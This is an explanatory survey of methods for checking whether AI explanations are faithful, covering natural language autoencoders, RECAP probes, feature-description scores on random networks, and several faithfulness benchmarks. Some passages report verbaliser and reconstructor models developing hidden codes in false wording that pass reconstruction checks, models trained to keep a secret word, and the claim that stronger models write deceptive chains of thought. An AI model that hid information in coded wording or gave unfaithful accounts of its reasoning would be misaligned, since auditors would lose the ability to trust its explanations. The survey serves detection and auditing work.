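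Ordinary behaviour has proved a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on the original NLA paper, collected unexpected behaviours from language models and tested what caused them. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone, and two other tools that read activations did not help either.

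The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. A judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because the activations then contain concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this explanation in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to keep one, by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

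An NLA might show the bank that the model represents the applicant's age, but the bank would still have to change the age to find out whether it affected the decision.

### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs produced false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often right if they were about themes rather than details, or if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent evidence. It warns that claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong in the same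 way, and comparing them with the input text cannot reveal those errors.

Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models. An AI judge found that the input text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of each NLA's claims. But another judge that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

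One of their examples suggests how false claims can help a reconstructor. The text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his surname as "Ellis", then "Gellell", then "Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two resemble "Grizzell", and a reconstructor could learn to use that resemblance.

When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. They then tried an alternative, Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations even when their average stays the same, as in the "horizontal" example. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness with fewer unsupported claims.

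| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" before the word appears, a description that correctly reports the plan may still count as unsupported by the text, but this does not explain invented names and quotations.

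### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers replicated Anthropic's procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba, to test how far reconstruction depends on true descriptions. For one NLA, they changed the procedure by telling Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false, though still related to the text. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts were "plausible", meaning true of the text.

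| Starting descriptions | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training for reconstruction did remove some useless content. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Unlike a fixed sentence, a false claim that varies with the text can help distinguish one activation from another.

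The researchers proposed two causes. First, a few true fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last word of a text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, as the near-misses for "Grizzell" did. Both causes may contribute, and the experiment does not show how much each did.

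The result comes from one small, old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's standard setup uses for that model. An AI judge scored the claims by comparing them with the text, not with the model's computation. Larger NLAs may well be more accurate, but one case is enough to show that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions.

### Changing one claim at a time

A more direct check is to change a single claim in the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. For example, a tester could change "the applicant is 67" to "the applicant is 40" and leave the rest alone. If the reconstruction is just as accurate afterwards, a good score for the whole description is no evidence for the claim about age.

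In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applied this check to 1,517 specific claims by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The full descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 1.6% to 4.2% of the claims made a difference, depending on how large a drop counted. The test misses some claims that matter. In a control where the activation did encode the topic, a version of the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Dividing the middle result of 2.1% by that rate gives only about 7.5%, though this correction is rough because the control differed from the main test.

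Many of the details were apparently missing from the activation itself. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple linear models that read information from activations. The probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. A verbaliser that must write specific sentences about such an activation is therefore likely to invent details.

Dingeto also found codes like the boat example. In all five standard runs on small artificial tasks, where the researcher knew exactly what each activation contained, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A second reconstructor that had never seen the verbaliser's output exposed these codes. With it, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the description that carried codes, while true claims kept their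 effect. EVAL-X similarly exposed L2X's one-pixel code by replacing the predictor that had learned it.

### Training a model to be easier to check

Attempts to fix the NLA itself failed. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction, for example, mostly taught it to restructure its sentences. Dingeto therefore changed the model under study. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to the model while it trains and has them predict chosen facts about the text from its activations. Training minimises

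language-modelling loss + w × the predictors' loss,

where w sets the importance of the second term. The model's own weights change to reduce both terms, so it learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear predictor can read. Afterwards, a tester trains a fresh probe and uses it to check claims about those facts.

In the artificial tasks, new probes could read all the chosen content, new NLAs stated it correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The method also worked in part on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Of the context words that new verbalisers stated, 44% to 46% were correct, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP. The probe was more reliable than the verbalisers' text. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

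Dingeto also tested the probe on deliberately falsified descriptions, replacing true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. Choosing the words this way avoided about 87% of the drop in score that false words would otherwise have caused. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it, which is no better than guessing.

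If the bank's developers had chosen age as one of the facts, an auditor could check the claim "the applicant is 67" without trusting the verbaliser. But an auditor couldn't add this safeguard to a finished model, and it covers only the facts that the developers chose. It also shows only what the model stores, which the model may not use. When Dingeto altered the stored content directly, the model's behaviour barely changed. The loan model could store the applicant's age in a readable form and still decide on income alone.

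### Automatic scores for single features

Descriptions can also apply to a single component of an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe or rate by hand, so researchers use language models for both.

One model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a description, such as "words about old age". Another model then uses the description to make predictions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), describes three ways to score the result:

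- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature will be at each token, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.
- In detection, the model picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.

These tests measure the simulatability of a component instead of a whole model, and they have a similar weakness. If texts about old people usually mention pensions, the description "words about old age" may score well for a feature that responds only to pensions. Šekrst and Geld note that such a description may fail when the data change.

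### What would a random network score?

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score shows that a model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the original models before any training. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them.

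In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored somewhat lower, but the gap narrowed as size increased. Variance explained was often similar too. But scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, so the metric can detect a complete lack of structure.

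A network with random weights still responds consistently to its input. The word "papers" always enters it as the same list of numbers, so a feature can respond only to that word. One feature from an untrained Pythia model responded this way and was described as concerning the word "papers". That description is faithful to what the feature responds to, but it is not evidence of anything the model learned.

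To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token. In trained models, this entropy rose in later layers. It was generally lower in random networks. Features in those networks that responded to many tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had a group of features with both high entropy and high scores.

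*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025, argues for such comparisons across the field. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it ran so many statistical tests that some results looked significant by chance. The paper notes that many methods, including feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

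It is useful to compare a single feature's score with the scores of features of similar entropy from a random network. If 30% of those score as high, the feature's score is unremarkable. If almost none do, the feature's description probably reflects something that training produced, although it could still name a correlated topic instead of the right one.

Researchers could run the same test on natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A random network's activations also depend on its input text, so an NLA trained on them might describe the text's topic well. If its descriptions were nearly as informative as those for a trained model, the informativeness tests would mostly be measuring what the text contained.

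## How can a benchmark separate faithful from merely plausible explanations?

Suppose developers build two loan models, one that decides by age alone and another that decides by income alone, and both deny a loan to a 67-year-old with a low income. The faithful explanation is "the applicant is 67" for the first model and "the applicant has a low income" for the second. To test a faithfulness metric, a tester can give it one of the models, that model's decision and both explanations, then check whether the faithful explanation scores better.

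The test needs both models. A metric that scores explanations by how reasonable they sound might rate "low income" higher each time, which is right for one model and wrong for the other, so it would be right half the time. With the income model alone, it would get a perfect score. Any metric that ignores the explained model, as REV does, would also be right half the time when tested on both models.

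A valid benchmark needs pairs of explanations that are equally convincing, or pairs in which each explanation is the faithful one in some cases. It also needs labels that record why each model gave its answer, and those labels can't come from the metrics under test. If a removal test supplied the labels, removal metrics would score well whether or not they measured faithfulness. The labeled reasons should also resemble the ones models ordinarily have. Existing benchmarks meet these conditions only in part.

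### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined the usual score for such tests. The diagnosticity of a metric F is

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v),

where u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that F ranks u above v. A metric that prefers the faithful explanation in 70 of 100 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.70, and guessing gives 0.50. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.79.

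Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which one explanation is certainly more faithful, but researchers still disagree about how to tell, which Chan and colleagues saw as a paradox. They instead used pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful, and proved that if at most a fraction ε of the pairs are mislabeled, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. In the example, if 10 of the 100 labels were wrong, the metric must have been right on 60 to 70 of the other 90, so its true diagnosticity would be between 0.67 and 0.78.

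The unfaithful explanation in each pair was a set of random importance scores, one for each word. The other explanation came from LIME, from a method that removes one word at a time, or from one of two gradient-based methods. The benchmark had 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, with three text datasets and two classifiers, one of which was Google's language model BERT.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
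|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.767 | 0.755 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.736 | 0.751 | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words return | 0.733 | 0.749 | 87.1 |
| Share of words to remove before the decision flips | 0.676 | 0.640 | 39.4 |
| Correlation of importance with probability after removing each word | 0.669 | 0.710 | 87.1 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 0.081 | 0.105 | 1 |

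Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest average scores and needed few model runs. But telling an attribution method's output from random numbers is easy. A random rationale such as "two-hour film" usually looks wrong to people too, so the two explanations in each pair are not equally plausible.

The labels also favour removal metrics. The method that removes one word at a time scores each word by how much its removal lowers the probability, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. Other labels may be wrong. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found integrated gradients no better than random for one of their models, and two of the six methods behind Chan's supposedly faithful explanations were versions of it. If they were no better than random here either, about a sixth of the labels would be wrong.

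The very low scores in the last row come from ties. Removing one word rarely flips a decision, so both explanations usually score 0, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. For example, a metric might score the faithful explanation higher in 8 of 100 pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 2, and both the same in 90. It ranks 80% of the untied pairs correctly, but its diagnosticity is 0.08 if ties count as zero and 0.53 if each counts as half a point.

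Small changes to a metric can matter as much as the choice of metric. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found average diagnosticities of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which partly erase each word according to its importance instead of deleting the top words, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The scores varied more between tasks than between attribution methods.

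### Giving two models different reasons for the same answer

Testing metrics on free-text explanations requires pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and random text can't serve as the unfaithful one because it would not pass for an explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates these pairs by changing the facts stored in a model, in a framework called Causal Diagnosticity. For example, one version of a model is changed to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Readers would find "London is the capital of France" just as absurd, so plausibility can't be used to tell which explanation is faithful.

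Researchers call this knowledge editing. One way to do it, MEMIT, alters the weights that store a fact. The main experiments use in-context editing instead, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. The benchmark has four tasks:

- In fact-checking, the model answers yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris.
- In the analogy task, it completes sentences such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", with France and Tonga as the options. One version has the real capitals and can reason from "capital of". The other learns that some capitals are different cities, which leaves only "city in".
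- In object counting, the two versions classify the objects in a list differently but arrive at the same count.
- In multi-hop reasoning, the model has to combine several facts, and the two explanations share much of their wording.

Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves, basing them on the edited facts, because a model may not mention an edit when it explains its answer.

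Four of the metrics damage a chain of thought and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Early answering cuts off part of the text, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. Paraphrasing rewords the text, and here a *stable* probability counts as a sign of faithfulness. The fifth metric for chains of thought is CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of input contributions. These are the diagnosticities for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

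| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
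| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Many of these scores are close to chance, and some are far below it. On multi-hop reasoning, no metric was significantly better than guessing. A metric can do well with one model and badly with the other, as filler tokens did on fact-checking.

This table doesn't support Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that filler tokens is the best metric overall. Filler tokens averages 0.49 across the eight results, against 0.55 for paraphrasing and 0.56 for CC-SHAP, and they call paraphrasing the most reliable when discussing these results. Filler tokens does lead in a separate comparison of four metrics on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can follow instructions, with scores from 0.578 to 0.934. For the 72-billion-parameter version, however, filler tokens scored only 0.218 on analogy and paraphrasing beat it on two of the four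 tasks, so the best metric for one model could easily be the wrong choice for another.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested two metrics for explanations that a model writes after answering: simulatability, with a small language model as the predictor, and the counterfactual test. Both scored between 0 and 0.08 in the main comparison. These scores probably count ties as failures, because simulatability scores about 0.50 when a tie earns half a point. Either way, a yes-or-no metric rarely separates the two explanations. For every metric based on damaged reasoning, versions that measured the change in probability did better, which supports Siegel and colleagues' case for using probabilities.

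### Does an edit fix the reasoning?

The labels are right only if each version of the model answers for the reason its edit supplies. A model whose prompt includes "the capital of France is Berlin" may give the same answer, "no", either because of that statement or because a prompt full of odd new facts makes it more likely to reject whatever comes next.

To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable the two explanations were to the edited model. They expected the faithful one to be more predictable, and in the fact-checking task it nearly always was. In the analogy task, this happened less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. Even the fact-checking result is weak evidence, because the prompt contains the new fact, and text that repeats the prompt is predictable to a model whether or not it used that fact to answer.

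A failed edit can reverse a label. If the model ignores the false capitals and reasons from the real ones, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes the faithful explanation, but the benchmark still treats it as the unfaithful one. With a fraction f of the labels reversed, a metric with true diagnosticity D would score

D(1 − f) + (1 − D)f.

A metric with D = 0.90 would score 0.66 if 30% of the labels were reversed and 0.34 if 70% were. Every metric would score 0.50 if half were reversed. CC-SHAP's 0.318 for Qwen on analogies could therefore be due to a bad metric or bad labels.

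It could also reflect a preference for one kind of sentence. Every pair in that task contrasts a statement about capitals with one about cities, and the two can't swap roles because "Paris is a city in France" is true in both versions. In object counting, the explanations are not equally plausible because one version has true facts and the other has false ones. The fact-checking pairs come closest to the design with two loan models.

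Damage to the text can also give the faithful explanation a high score. In one fact-checking case, the prompt states that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling. The explanation repeats this, and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.96 when asked whether he plays baseball. Early answering cuts the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability falls to 0.05, for a score of 0.91. Nobody can tell how much of that fall comes from the missing reason and how much from the broken sentence.

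When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own explanations, the filler-tokens metric scored between 0.485 and 0.528, about the same as guessing. Paraphrasing did best, scoring between 0.510 and 0.670. Zaman and Srivastava report that scores for prepared and model-written explanations correlate at 0.90 or more within each task, although the ranking of the metrics changes. A correlation can be that high if a few metrics score far below the rest, even when the order of the others changes. Some of the drop in scores may come from less certain labels, because the model's own explanations often failed to mention the edit. But people need to assess the explanations that models write themselves, and metrics that did well on prepared explanations did not reliably do well on these.

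### Knowing which passage a model used

A benchmark can test an explanation against a known source when the model's answer shows which source it used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that a model can answer either from memory or from a passage in its prompt. In one example, the model answers from memory that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara" when given the passage, it must have taken the word from there, so a faithful feature attribution should give the passage a high score.

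The researchers keep only cases in which the passage contradicts what the model has memorized. The prompt contains one contradictory passage, one irrelevant passage containing a distracting answer, two contradictory passages, or one of each kind. When there are two passages, they test both orders.

One measure is whether the passage that the model used ranks above the other. Another is whether the word that the model gave as its answer ranks first. A third is normalised mutual information:

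NMI = I(Y; X) / H(Y)

Y is the source that the model used, and X is the list of the highest importance scores within the passages. A value of 1 means that the importance scores fully determine which source the model used. Because this is a measure of mutual information, it would also be 1 if a method always gave its high scores to the wrong passage, but the ranking measure would reveal that mistake.

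Sun and colleagues tested four attribution methods on five language models. Their own method, MechLight, which draws on the attention components that matter most when a model uses its context, was the best in every scenario. Integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most scenarios. All four methods got less accurate as the passages got longer, and all were biased by the position of the passages. Integrated gradients and removing words one at a time favoured the passage nearer the question, while attention weights and MechLight favoured the earlier one. A benchmark that always put the right passage in the same place would have hidden this bias or given higher scores to the methods that favoured that place.

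These labels are more certain than those from edited facts, but they cover less. They establish where the model got the word "Ankara", but not why it preferred that answer to "Calgary", which appears in a second passage. The framework tests attribution methods rather than metrics, but each case could supply a pair of explanations for testing metrics, one highlighting "Ankara" and the other "Calgary". The two look equally reasonable, but only the first matches the model's answer. A metric that succeeds on such pairs might still fail on the loan model, which doesn't copy its decision from the file.

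The *LIBERTy* benchmark comes closer to loan decisions, with three datasets about detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. It tests explanations of how much a concept, such as a person's age, affected an output. An explicit causal model determines what each text contains. When one concept changes, whatever depends on it changes too, and a language model then writes the new version. For example, making a job applicant younger might also shorten their career, which avoids impossible people such as a 25-year-old with 40 years of experience.

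The tester can run the explained model on both versions and compare the change in its output with the explanation. This controls which facts differ, but it assumes that the causal model is realistic and that the language model changed nothing else in the text. Like simulatability, the comparison can't detect differences in internal calculation. *LIBERTy* found that existing explanation methods could be improved substantially. It also found that proprietary models responded much less to demographic concepts than other models, probably because of training to reduce bias. A benchmark that used such models would have few cases in which age is the true reason.

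### Comparing explanations with what happens inside

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, object that tests based on changed inputs treat the model as a black box. The changed word may also not be the only cause of a new answer. Their method looks for an explanation's content in the model's activations. It first extracts the concepts that the explanation cites, then tests whether each one matters inside the model, and finally calculates

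F = (1/p) Σ 1[Iᵢ > 0],

where p is the number of concepts and Iᵢ is the internal importance of concept i. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass the test.

One task uses two-step questions, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. If its explanation names Bergman, the researchers use a tool called Patchscopes to turn selected activations into text. The explanation counts as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" appears in that text at least once. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, 68.8% of explanations passed when the answer was correct and 60.2% when it was wrong. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 51.1% and 32.6%.

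When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, its explanations named the right person in 77.8% of cases, but Patchscopes found that person in the model's activations in only 64.9%. The model may have reached some answers by a shortcut, such as a remembered link between *Persona* and Sweden, and added Bergman to the explanation afterwards. It is also possible that Patchscopes missed him. Bhan and colleagues can't tell which happened in a given case, because they have no ground truth for when the model took a shortcut.

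Finding a name doesn't prove that the model used it either. Dingeto's models stored facts in a readable form that barely affected their behaviour. A version of *NeuroFaith* provides better evidence of use by manipulating a concept inside the model and measuring the effect. Searching many activations also raises the chance of a false match. If a tool wrongly reported a given name in 2% of activations, independently each time, a search of 20 activations would find it at least once 33% of the time. Searching for a different Swedish director's name would show how often this happens, just as random networks provide a baseline for feature descriptions.

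The method is therefore another metric that needs testing and can't supply known answers. The same is true of the method in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which uses activation patching. It swaps activations between runs of a model to find which parts affect the answer and which affect the explanation, then compares the two. This avoids strange inputs, but Bhan and colleagues point out that such comparisons leave out what the activations mean.

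Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a large collection of model answers and explanations that records how important each part of the input was to the answer and to the explanation. They found that Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the importance scores, indicated agreement more reliably than cosine similarity, which also depends on their sizes. Suppose that four facts in a loan file have importance scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 for the answer, and 10, 1, 2 and 3 for the explanation. Cosine similarity is 0.96 because the largest score dominates, while Spearman correlation is 0.20 because the other three scores are in reverse order.

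Neither number shows that the explanation is faithful. Like CC-SHAP, they leave out what the explanation says, and both sets of importance scores come from attribution methods, which may be wrong in the same way. Admoni and colleagues also trained models to bring the two sets closer together, and the improvement carried over to other subject areas without making the answers less accurate. To find out whether the explanations also became more faithful, the researchers would need cases where they already knew why the model gave its answer.

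### Labels from expert readers

Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same output, but a loan applicant, for example, gets only one. A metric can rank every pair correctly and still be useless for judging a single explanation. Suppose a metric gives 0.9 and 0.6 to the faithful and unfaithful explanations of one decision, and 0.4 and 0.1 to those of another. Its diagnosticity is 1, but no cut-off separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because an unfaithful one scored 0.6 and a faithful one 0.4.

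*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,000 individual chains of thought, each labelled for faithfulness. Four language models wrote them while answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each one separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Agreement between the experts (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97, but it was measured after this process, so it doesn't show how often two independent readers would agree.

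As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for visible signs that a chain of thought justified an answer chosen in advance, or that its steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24.4%, followed by selective explanation, at 19.7%.

Such signs are only indirect evidence. A careful argument about debt would show none of them, even if the applicant's religion had decided the case. A chain of thought with a missing step might be accurate if the model skipped that step. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgements of this kind may be unsound while people can see so little of what happens inside a model.

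The labels also correlate with whether the answer was correct. The experts labeled 23% of the chains of thought unfaithful when the answer was correct, and 52% when it was wrong. The labels don't show whether models explain themselves less faithfully when they are wrong, or whether experts look harder for faults when they can see that the answer is wrong.

Shen and colleagues used the labels to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for how well four of them found the unfaithful cases, averaged over the four sets of questions.

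| Model that wrote the reasoning | Random guessing | Adding mistakes | Early answering | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 47.5 | 40.1 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.7 | 35.1 | 27.1 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4 | 40.1 | 45.9 | 47.4 |

The judge, a language model that reads the whole chain of thought, did best on average for all four models. We would expect this even if it couldn't detect hidden reasons, because it reads the same text as the experts and can look for the same signs. Other metrics damage the reasoning and measure something the experts never saw, so when one of them disagrees with a label, the metric may be right. The benchmark is good evidence that a judge can imitate expert readers, but weak evidence that it can recognise faithful explanations.

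The judge's F1 scores were lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini mostly because there were fewer unfaithful cases to find, which also lowered the score for random guessing. Shen and colleagues infer from the lower scores that stronger models write more deceptive explanations, which are harder to catch. But the judge's margin over random guessing was clearly smaller only for Gemini, at 24 points, compared with about 34 for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 32 for GPT-4o-mini.

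### From planted reasons to ordinary ones

More recent work has not produced a general answer key. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* states that it measures only how much metrics agree, not whether any of them is valid.

Planted reasons are usually simple. An edited fact is a single sentence in the prompt, and a model that copies "Ankara" from a passage needs only that passage. But a decision on a real loan file may depend on dozens of entries, some of which matter only in combination. A metric could identify the single sentence every time and still miss the combined effect of a short credit history and high credit use.

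A bank could make a more demanding test by training several models on realistic files, each to follow a different rule. One might use only age, another only income, and a third both together. The bank would then score each metric on files that all the models deny. Each explanation would be faithful for one model and merely plausible for the others. A model may not learn the intended rule, though. One meant to use age might use retirement status instead, so the bank would have to check it on files where the two differ, such as those of 67-year-olds who still work.

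The bank could then choose a metric and its cut-off using all but one kind of rule, and save that kind for the final test. If a metric chosen on single-factor rules also worked on the combined rule, the bank would have some reason to expect it to work on its real model. If the metric failed, the bank would have learned this before relying on it for denial notices.
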